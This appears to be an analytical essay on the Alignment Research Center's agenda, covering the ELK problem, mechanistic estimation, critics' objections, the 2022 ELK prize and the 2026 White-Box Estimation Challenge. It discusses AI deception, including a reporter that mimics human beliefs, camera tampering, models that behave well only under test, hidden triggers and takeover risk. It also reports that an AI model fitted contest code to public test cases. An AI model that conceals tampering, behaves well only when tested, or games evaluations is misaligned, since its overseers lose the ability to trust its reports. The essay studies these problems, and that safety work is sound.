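*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the ELK problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

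Some of these plans would stop a thief, but others would let the diamond be stolen and tamper with the camera so that it still appears to be there. People who see only the video would approve of both kinds. But the predictor can forecast the false video correctly only if its calculations somehow account for the tampering, so it has information that the owner needs. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is really there and get an answer based on that information.

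The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the right answer, and hope its answers will be equally honest on harder ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

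| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a convincing fake | No | Yes |

The third case can't appear in the training data with the right label, because the people writing the labels would be fooled too. In the other two cases the reporters give identical answers, so their scores don't favour the honest one. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

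### Proposing a method and trying to break it

ARC describes its research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method for training the reporter. The breaker describes a scenario in which that method could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can object that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would still produce the honest reporter. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another method.

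Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for a counterexample. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and it must have the information that shows the answer is wrong. The imagined world only has to be possible. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses these counterexamples to look for a solution that works in the worst case, so even an improbable counterexample counts, as *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out.

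In one round, the builder suggests that a person should operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label the examples truthfully. If a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. Training would now penalize a reporter that imitates the observer, while the direct translator would get the answer right.

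The breaker responds with a better imitator. This reporter still reasons as a person would, but more thoroughly, so it checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. It does as well as the direct translator on everything the operator can devise. Later the AI system attacks the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The imitator checks its 100 weaknesses, finds that nobody has used them, and reports that the diamond is safe. The builder loses the round to this counterexample, and nobody had to train a model to find it.

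In the next round, the builder gives people AI assistants to help them learn about transistors too. The breaker replies that training a network may take fewer resources than discovering such facts through science, so the assistants could need far more resources than the system they are meant to check. The builder then proposes searching directly for whatever picture of the world would best help people predict the videos. But that picture might describe the vault in terms so unfamiliar that nobody could find the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues also considered other strategies, including rewarding simpler or faster reporters, and found none that worked in the worst case.

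### What survives the game

By ARC's account, the method lets researchers test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real model, and study failures that present models are too weak to show. They also count an idea as a failure if they try to make it more precise and can't. Christiano and colleagues admitted that many machine learning researchers think alignment theory lacks good feedback, and said they shared many of those concerns, but they thought the method gave them enough feedback to make real progress.

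That is a fair claim about rejecting bad ideas. The transistor story is a good reason to give up on the operator strategy as a complete solution, and an outsider can check it for mistakes. Surviving the game is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that the players have not yet thought of a counterexample. Christiano has described alternating between builder and breaker in his own work, and he may well overlook the same problem in both roles. ARC invited outsiders to play in a contest, which its *ELK prize results* describes. ARC regards a strategy that survives as ready for experiments, but not as proven.

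The game can also reject a strategy that would work on every AI system anyone ever builds, because the breaker wins by describing even one improbable system on which the strategy fails. ARC accepts this because it fears that methods suited to current models may stop working too quickly for anyone to replace them. A funder who finds the breaker's counterexamples far-fetched would reasonably give a defeat less weight.

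The game also has no formal rule for deciding what a model "knows". Christiano and colleagues did not expect to have one until they had solved the problem, and left the decision to human judgement. The lack of a rule mattered little in 2021, when every strategy clearly failed, but it would matter a great deal if someone claimed a solution.

ARC also hoped that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving ELK, or would at least understand much better what made it difficult. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Few research groups write down numerical forecasts like these. But he defined major progress as something that would qualitatively change ARC's own picture of the problem, so only ARC could judge whether it had happened.

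### From ELK to heuristic arguments

ARC's next idea was to look for the reason behind a model's prediction instead of questioning the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. Normally, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, an alarm should go off. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described this as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

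The alarm requires a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A proof would be enough, but nobody can prove much of interest about a large network. In their 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu turned to heuristic arguments, a looser kind of reasoning that mathematicians use when they have no proof. Someone making such an argument assumes that two things are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and then revises the estimate.

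For example, if you toss three coins, the chance that the first two both land heads is 1/4, and so is the chance that the last two do. Treating these as unrelated gives a 1/16 chance that both happen. The true chance is 1/8, because the second coin appears in both conditions. Pointing out the shared coin explains the error and corrects it. ARC conjectures that whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong, there is a fairly short explanation. It calls this the no-coincidence principle.

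ARC hoped to find such reasons automatically, in networks with billions of connections. The explanations might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, but another program could use them. For some time, though, ARC could not say how good an estimate had to be. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that ARC had previously had no particular benchmark for its progress.

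### A target taken from sampling

The benchmark they chose is the method everyone already uses. To estimate a network's average output, run it on N random inputs and take the average of the results. The mean squared error of this estimate is

σ² / N

where σ² is the variance of the output, a measure of how much it differs from one input to another. A hundred times as many samples make the typical error ten times smaller.

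Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one in a million requests, which would mean around 1,000 catastrophes in a billion requests. If each output is scored 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a catastrophe. That is almost exactly p, so the typical error with N samples is about √(p/N). With 10,000 samples, the error is about 0.00001, ten times the probability being estimated. About 99% of such tests would contain no catastrophes and would look the same as tests of a perfectly safe model. Estimating p to within about 10% would take 100 million samples.

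Knowing how the model works can make the chance of a rare catastrophe much easier to estimate. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, so an investigator would need roughly 10¹⁸ samples to detect it. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total.

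Under ARC's "matching sampling principle", every type of network should have a mechanistic method that is, on average, at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. If the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are random, the method must achieve this without any extra information. For a particular network, such as one that a company has trained, the method may also use a short explanation of the network's structure.

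ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen outputs resemble observed ones. If analysis of a network suggests an average output of zero, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs, someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always returns 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep assuming an average of zero for the rest until there was an explanation for a different average. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but makes more sense for one that might behave well only when it recognises a test.

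Neyman and colleagues expect the principle to hold because anything sampling can reliably detect should have a cause. If a circuit that should answer yes half the time does so only 49% of the time, about 10,000 samples will reveal the difference. The cause might be that only 10 of the circuit's 100 input bits affect the answer. Given an explanation that identifies those bits, the mechanistic method can check all 1,024 combinations of their values.

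Their first statement of the principle allowed the explanation to contain the answer, which is the kind of loophole a breaker looks for. They closed it by requiring the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. The principle is still a conjecture, but researchers can choose a type of network, devise a method and measure whether it beats sampling.

### Random networks, layer by layer

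ARC's clearest result so far is about simple networks with random weights. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of a list of numbers and applies a fixed function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the network's average output without running any inputs through it.

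Their method passes summary statistics from one layer to the next. The simplest useful version keeps the average of each number, in a list μ, and a table Σ of how much the numbers vary, separately and together. If W is the layer's table of weights, then after the weighted sums these become

Wμ and WΣWᵀ

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This step is exact. In the next step, the method treats each sum as if it followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). A sum with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 comes out of ReLU with an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. These figures go into the next layer, and the last layer's average is the estimate.

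Real sums don't follow a bell curve exactly, so more accurate versions also keep statistics that measure the difference, such as how lopsided the distribution is. These statistics are called cumulants, and K is the highest order the method keeps. The average is first-order, the variance second-order and lopsidedness third-order.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of values in each layer). The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and ReLU is not a polynomial, so they tested ReLU networks by experiment, comparing the method's estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples.

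| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best mechanistic estimates compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of around 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of around 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

The method does worse on deep networks because each layer's approximation adds to the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers could multiply the error by eight, while the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth. For any given depth, the method still beats sampling if the network is wide enough. But the principle remains unproven even for the simplest random networks, because nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or how to handle narrow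 networks when the estimate has to be very precise.

The results for rare events bear more directly on safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing that an event never happens if the event is rarer than about one in 5,695. The mechanistic method had a relative error of under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer.

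Wu and colleagues' theory also made predictions that could have failed. It implied that without two particular corrections the method would stop improving as networks got wider, and the method did stop improving when they removed the corrections. ARC did not have this kind of feedback in 2021. Wu and colleagues also thank anonymous reviewers for comments on the first version, so people outside ARC had examined it.

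The practical benefits are still small. Wu and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but most of their current software's running time goes to steps that hardly affect that count. They also used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees apply only to random networks. Training gives a model its abilities and any hidden motives, so the method can't yet handle the networks that matter for safety.

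### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of it. He wrote three posts about the obstacles he saw. ARC supported him in writing them, and Hilton (2025) recommended them on ARC's website in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0%. He understood that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%.

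Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from the world. A language model that reads "Barack" tends to continue with "Obama". The reason lies in American history and can't be found by analyzing the network, so an explanation has to treat the pattern as a brute fact. But an explanation is useless for safety if it may also treat as a brute fact that the model behaves well when people ask it to. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may treat this way. He had also noticed that ARC's researchers often postponed their hardest questions until they had solved this one, on which they had made little progress.

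A search for explanations could also waste compute. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that deceives people. To avoid this, the search would have to look only for explanations that the model itself uses, and Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define those.

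He expected the alarm that flags unusual reasons to go off too often. For example, a thief might send a swarm of tiny robots, and the vault's AI system might build its own swarm and save the diamond. The camera would then show the diamond for a reason that never occurred in training, so the alarm would go off even though nothing was wrong. The alarm might also miss real treachery, because a model that had behaved well only to gain power could turn on its owners for the same reason.

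Matolcsi thought that estimating rare events in real language models might be impossible. He asked how anyone could calculate the chance that a chatbot, given ten random words, would write a hundred words ending in a threat to kill the user. Christiano himself had proposed a harder case, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular huge number. Developers who don't know the factors can't deliberately put them in a test, and almost any set of inputs they construct will have a negligible chance of including them.

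Matolcsi acknowledged that he may have misunderstood the plan, so some of these objections could be wrong. In more than a year as a full-time researcher at ARC, he never managed to describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who originated it. That weakens his criticism a little, but it also shows how hard the agenda was to assess in those years. A grantmaker with a few weeks to spend on the plan had little chance of understanding it.

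### ARC's answers

One ARC researcher replied in 2025 that the best case for the work was the more modest goal of developing a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, but conceded after further discussion that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts.

Christiano gave bolder answers after he returned to ARC in 2026. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to leave some facts about pure computation unexplained, such as how much a queen is worth in chess. Christiano now thinks ARC has to explain all of them. Given the rules and a particular opponent, a mechanistic method should be able to predict, more accurately than playing out the games, how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the data, such as which names go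 together, may remain unexplained, and ARC would choose the simplest set of these that accounts for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to qualify, but "This model always behaves well" is not, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

He also thinks ARC no longer needs a rule for dividing up the search's effort. ARC now wants a single explanation, roughly the size of the network, that covers all the structure the network acquired in training. It would leave unimportant details to the estimation method, which could work them out given enough time.

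These answers are clearer than what Matolcsi had to work with, and under them ARC can't blame brute facts about the world if it fails to explain a network that only plays chess. But Christiano says the answers also make the agenda more ambitious and move the difficulty to an earlier stage. He expects to test the distinction between data and computation fairly quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do. The 2026 result on rare events partly answers another complaint, that ARC's early method did worse than an existing alternative, but only for random networks. The objection about false alarms has had less attention.

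### The missing parts

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the state of its agenda in 2026. ARC hopes to watch a model as it trains, record the structure it acquires, use that record to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. Winer was speaking for himself, and he was frank about how much of this ARC doesn't know how to do.

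| What the plan needs | Winer's account in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimates for many kinds of computation | Several successes, including wide random networks |
| A way to find structure in trained networks and use it | Not one non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world data | Very little concrete work, but now a set of definite technical questions |
| A definition of the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part |
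| An alarm for good results reached for the wrong reasons (optional) | Mostly on the back burner |

The alarm is the part closest to the original ELK problem, since it would distinguish a safe diamond from a hacked camera. Winer wrote that he couldn't begin to say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic about it.

He also wrote that good small examples of finding and using structure would be a big success, and that continued failure to produce any would be "a huge red flag". These criteria are more useful to a funder than most statements of progress, because someone who can't follow the mathematics can still ask ARC each year whether it has such an example.

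### Christiano's odds and time limit

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, an estimate that depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, which ARC needs to be true to explain a model during training. If both claims hold, he believes the result would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for some smaller benefits and the fact that ARC will probably fail, he guesses that its next few years of work might lower that risk from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

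He added that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Few theoretical agendas come with any time limit, let alone one this short. But "significant" is vague, and his announcement did not say which result would settle the matter. If a failing agenda had a 50% chance of being exposed within a year, and a sound one would never appear to fail, a year without bad news would raise the chance of success from 10% to about 18%. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, the chance of success would rise to about 11%.

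The year ends in 2027. On 12 November 2026, the newest entry on the Alignment Research Center's blog was still Winer's account. That is weak evidence about how the research is going, since ARC described its work on random networks in 2025, before it had finished the proof, and published the full paper in May 2026. ARC has also used its blog to announce a contest for outsiders to improve on its estimates.

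### Drift or sharpening

In five years ARC has gone from asking whether an AI system will tell the truth about a diamond to estimating the average output of untrained networks. This shift might have reminded Lakatos of Carnap's work on coloured balls. ARC now gives lower priority to the alarm that linked the two problems, and most of its finished results are about random objects, which are easier to analyse than trained ones.

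ARC has also done several things that a drifting group usually doesn't. It announced each change and gave reasons, it recommended its critic's posts to readers of its own site, and Wu and colleagues reported where their method performs worse than sampling. The new target is much easier to fail than the old one. Anyone with enough computing power can now compare ARC's estimates with sampling, whereas in 2021 the researchers had to agree among themselves on whether a story about a vault was convincing.

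The agenda now has clearer tests of correctness and progress, which outsiders can check. Whether it will make AI systems safer is almost as uncertain as before, because that depends on trained networks. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final set of weights is trained. That is a very small step towards a language model, but in the right direction. Matolcsi has said he would change his mind if one method could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

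ARC could easily spend the next few years studying new types of random network. Winer notes that ARC still learns from each one, and that the work is easy to divide among academics in different fields. It would probably produce a steady supply of sound papers. If most of ARC's results in 2027 are about random networks and it still has no good example from a trained network, its funders should count that as drift, even if every new estimate beats sampling.

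## Prize contests as a test by outsiders

Outsiders have found it hard to judge whole research agendas like MIRI's and ARC's. A prize contest avoids some of this difficulty because an entrant only has to solve one problem from the agenda. But what a contest can show depends on how the winners are chosen. ARC's own researchers judged proposals for solving ELK in 2022, while a computer program ranked the entries for a numerical task that ARC set in 2026.

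### The ELK contest of 2022

Soon after publishing its report on ELK, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions. Entrants played the builder in ARC's game, and ARC's researchers played the breaker. ARC said it might close the contest early, which made at least one person reluctant to start an entry.

By mid-January, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won another $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the time the contest closed in February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

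More than a quarter of the proposals therefore earned some money, but no prize came near the $50,000 maximum and nobody solved ELK.

People suggested many ways to favour an honest reporter over one that says what a human would believe. Three of them show how the game usually went:

- Make the AI system think in human concepts, so that its knowledge is easy to translate. The breaker replies that a system without this restriction may predict better, so developers who accept the restriction would fall behind those who don't. ARC wanted a method that cost little extra.
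- Give the people who label the training examples a better camera than the one the system learns from. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to imitate a person with the better camera, and would then be wrong whenever a thief fools both cameras.
- Train a second component to lie on purpose, and penalise the reporter if it uses about as much computation as the liar. A dishonest reporter could escape this penalty by doing some pointless extra work. The entrant who proposed this did not win a prize.

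ARC planned to publish the proposals together with its counterexamples, so a proposal could win money and still fail. This was a reasonable way to reward original thinking, but it makes the number of prizes a poor measure of progress. ARC also wrote the problem, set the standard of proof and decided which ideas were interesting, so an entrant who thought a method only needed to work on realistic systems, not in the worst case, could not win that argument by entering.

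The lack of a solution is also weak evidence that ELK is impossible. If a worst-case solution exists, a contest lasting less than two months might have had a 10% chance of finding it. On that assumption, the failure should lower Christiano's estimate that a solution exists from 50% to about 47%.

The contest attracted new people. One winner had joined LessWrong only about a month earlier and said the award made them want to try harder at ELK. Another gave part of the credit to a stranger's forum comment and suggested that ARC pay the commenter a quarter of the prize money. By 2026, ARC described the prizes it had offered before that year as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

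Other judged contests have set broader tasks. The AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano started with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev in 2017, was open to new work on any part of alignment. Its first round drew more than 40 entries, and six winners shared $15,000. The later Alignment Awards offered prizes for progress on the shutdown problem and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A prize for the best work on a broad subject can find good researchers, but awarding it is little evidence that any particular agenda is succeeding, because somebody will nearly always deserve it.

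### A contest with a numerical score

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge with a warm-up round on 28 May 2026 and ran it with AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests. Entrants wrote a program that takes the weights of a random neural network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. A white-box method examines the weights, while a black-box method only runs the network and observes its outputs. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC allowed both because it wanted the best algorithm of any kind, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely.

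The score for each network, where lower is better, was

MSE × max(0.1, C/B)

MSE is the mean squared error of the estimates, C is the amount of computation the program used and B is its budget. A program that used half its budget therefore had its error halved. One that used less than a tenth got no further reward, so that nobody could win with an inaccurate guess that took very little computation. The original rules, in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, set this limit at a half.

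The computing budget in each round was enough to run the network roughly 65,000 times. The organisers used about 15,000 times as much computation to find the reference answers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), so entrants could not copy their method.

ARC's own method does best on wide, shallow networks, so the number of layers divided by the width is a rough measure of how hard each round was for that method.

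| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Prizes | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | None announced | Extensions of ARC's own method |
| Phase 1, 18 June to 31 July | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 | Mostly variations on sampling |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 | Extensions of ARC's method did far better than pure sampling |

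### Sampling wins Phase 1

AIcrowd has said that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. Entrants' published write-ups give more detail. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026), a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 entrants, surveyed these write-ups with the help of an AI model.

| Method | Public score, in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
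| Formulas that track averages and variances, without sampling | About 8.6 to 9.3 at best |
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 |
| Sampling in evenly spread directions | 1.55 |
| Evenly spread directions, skipping inactive neurons and correcting with formulas | 0.91 |
| Formulas with the exact averages and variances at every layer (hypothetical) | 0.55 |

The large gain over plain sampling came from using the geometry of the inputs. The contest's networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. A program can therefore account for the input's size exactly and only needs to average over its direction. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random directions with 66,048 directions spread very evenly by a known mathematical construction, and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Another team independently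 chose the same directions. A third entrant then proved that, for an idealised, very wide network, no other fixed set of that many directions with positive weights could reduce the error by more than about 0.02%.

Team Puffi, which had the best score among these write-ups, also used formulas in the style of ARC's. Its program sampled the network, used formulas to make a second estimate of the averages at the ninth layer, and corrected the final answer using the difference between the two estimates. The correction reduced the error by about 18% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. White-box analysis improved sampling but did not come close to replacing it.

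One team tested whether better formulas could have won. It replaced the approximate averages and variances at each layer with the true ones, which it had found by far more sampling than the rules allowed. Even this ideal version would have placed only about fifth on the public leaderboard at the time, which suggests that small improvements to the simplest formulas would not have been enough to win at this depth. This kind of experiment is a good way to find out what a line of research could achieve before anyone spends years on it.

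The survey covers only entrants who published. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one of them looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all without an explanation. Cash prizes for the best scores gave people a reason to keep their methods secret during the contest. Winners must eventually release their code under an open-source licence, but other entrants can keep theirs private.

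### Cheating the counter

A contest judged by people can reward entrants for pleasing the judges, and one scored by software can reward them for fooling the software. ARC warned at the start of its contest that the software counting each program's computation was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts stored in memory. ARC held entrants responsible for any cheating in their programs, even if an AI model had written the code.

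The organisers also had to guard against programs fitted to the test networks. They graded each Phase 1 entry on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out that one entry used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to be chance. AIcrowd answered that prizes would depend only on a further test with newly generated networks.

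Some of the misconduct, or suspected misconduct, came to light because entrants checked one another's work:

- Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had scores that no published method could explain. The organisers removed both when they rescored Phase 1, without a technical explanation.
- An entrant discovered that the counter missed some of the arithmetic in one kind of operation, which roughly doubled the budget. The entrant used the flaw, then reported it and declared their own top-ten score invalid, as jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, describes.
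- Another entrant noticed a sudden improvement in a program that an AI model was writing. A different model checked it and found that the first had fitted the program to the public test cases.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counter. In Phase 1, entrants could use other software, but its running time counted against their budget.

### Phase 2 and a change of shape

Phase 2 used networks four times as wide and half as deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says this was meant to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for the version of their method that most entrants built on, the error grows as the cube of the ratio of layers to width. If so, the eightfold fall in that ratio would make the error about 500 times smaller. By this measure, Phase 2 was easier for ARC's approach than even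 the warm-up round.

504aldo, an entrant who ranked about tenth in September, described one such method in detail in *Everything we tried*. 504aldo started from ARC's published algorithm, which would have needed 3.7 times the budget on these networks, and reorganised the calculation to fit well within it. The finished program scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. Some sampling methods from Phase 1 beat pure sampling by a factor of about seven, so even if they worked equally well here, 504aldo's program would still score roughly 30 times better than they did.

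Part of the improvement came from a new idea. ARC's more accurate algorithms also track a fourth-order statistic, which 504aldo did not have enough compute to calculate in full. One number per layer, multiplied by statistics the program already had, could replace most of it. This roughly halved the error without extra compute, though nobody has explained why it works. Another team tried to confirm the pattern and found that it faded in the deeper layers of its own program. The two teams worked out that they had measured different quantities, and 504aldo corrected a mistake in the write-up. A good referee might have found the same mistake, but probably not within a few weeks and with a rival program to compare.

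The rest of 504aldo's climb came from doing the same calculation with less arithmetic. One person who had copied the program changed a single setting, improved the score by 3.5% and rose fourteen places. A leaderboard score doesn't show whether an improvement came from this kind of engineering or from a new insight. ARC therefore set aside $30,000 of the prize money for the best algorithmic contributions, which it would choose itself. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas that improve the score over heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. So part of the contest is judged rather than scored, although the judges start from entries that have already done well on a public test.

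As of early December 2026, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published the official winners of either phase, although one entrant had expected the Phase 2 results on 15 November. The original timetable included a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, provisionally on 11 and 12 December. The scores from both phases are provisional until the results on new networks are public, and the entrants who led Phase 2 in September may have used better methods than 504aldo's.

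### AI models as outsiders

ARC encouraged entrants to use AI models and said it held the contest partly to find out how far the models could get. In most late write-ups from Phase 1, entrants disclosed that AI agents had run much of the work. 504aldo, whose report ran to 82 pages, never opened a code editor. 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote every line of the program.

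This weakens one of the usual arguments for contests, that they find talented people. A high rank may now reflect an entrant's AI model and patience more than their suitability for a job at ARC. But it also lets a group with a clear numerical target have hundreds of ideas tried for a modest sum. 504aldo listed 25 failed ideas, with measurements, and another entrant listed 69. Researchers seldom publish such lists, and ARC can use them to avoid repeating the work.

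The ELK contest would be much harder to run this way. An AI model could write thousands of proposals, but ARC's researchers would have to look for a counterexample to each, or trust another model to do so.

### What the contests say about the agenda

A scored contest always has a winner, so the winning method is what matters. Phase 1 was the harder and more informative test of ARC's matching sampling principle, which is meant to cover deep networks too. Sampling won that phase, which is some evidence against ARC's approach. It does not refute the principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist that nobody found in six weeks. But it is stronger evidence than the failure of the ELK contest was against ELK, because hundreds of people in this contest had a precise target and could see how close they were.

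ARC responded by changing the shape of the networks, as it had warned entrants it might. A round in which its methods could compete was more likely to improve them. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC said in July that it still expected its kind of method to win in the long run, and that it planned to build a strong sampling program for comparison. But a funder should not treat success in Phase 2 as making up for the result of Phase 1. ARC could make its next contest more informative by naming in advance a depth at which it expects mechanistic methods to win, and a date by which failure would count against the agenda. One of its researchers has said that if no adequate method exists for random networks, ARC wants to find out soon and give up on the project.

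Neither phase tested whether the agenda will make AI systems safer, because none of the networks had been trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction, where random networks are part of the starting case and each training step must then be handled in turn. He expects the training steps to be much harder. Several entrants asked for a contest on trained networks. ARC replied that people could then use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a predictor to the kind of trained network the contest used, and that mechanistic methods would struggle to beat it. This is a real design problem, but it leaves the most important part of the agenda without an outside test.

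A mathematical counterexample can settle a question that a leaderboard leaves open. ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic methods can always do slightly better than sampling. Suppose someone records the squared error of a sampling estimate after each sample and adds up the results. The total is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. ARC's stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method always keeps the corresponding total finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that they had found such methods for several kinds of problem, but that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof while the two organisations were working together. The original principle, which only asks mechanistic methods to match sampling, still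 stands.

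## Online forums as reviewers, and the charge of insularity

Online forums let outsiders criticise any part of a research agenda at any time, whereas a contest lets them test one small part for a few months. Researchers who avoid journals get much of their public criticism on these forums. The two main ones are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for specialists whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Critics say the community around these forums is insular and that researchers therefore mostly hear from people who share their assumptions.

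### Posting, voting and the yearly review

The team behind LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum in October 2018. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The founders said that two decades earlier they might have worked on a journal or a conference, but that a forum could now offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The site's *Welcome and FAQ* lists advantages including immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", meaning that readers vote on the work.

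The Forum started with 50 to 100 members, who could post and comment directly. Everyone else posts on LessWrong, and members can promote good posts and comments from there to the Forum. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can criticise it. Researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that working on alignment for a living is not enough.

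On LessWrong, moderators check each newcomer's first contribution, and readers then vote posts and comments up or down. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how people there discuss AI risk, notes that some users' votes count for more than others'. A vote's weight grows with the user's karma, the points they have earned from votes on their own posts and comments. The weighting protects specialist discussions from a crowd that knows little about the subject, but it also gives the most influence to people whose earlier contributions the community liked.

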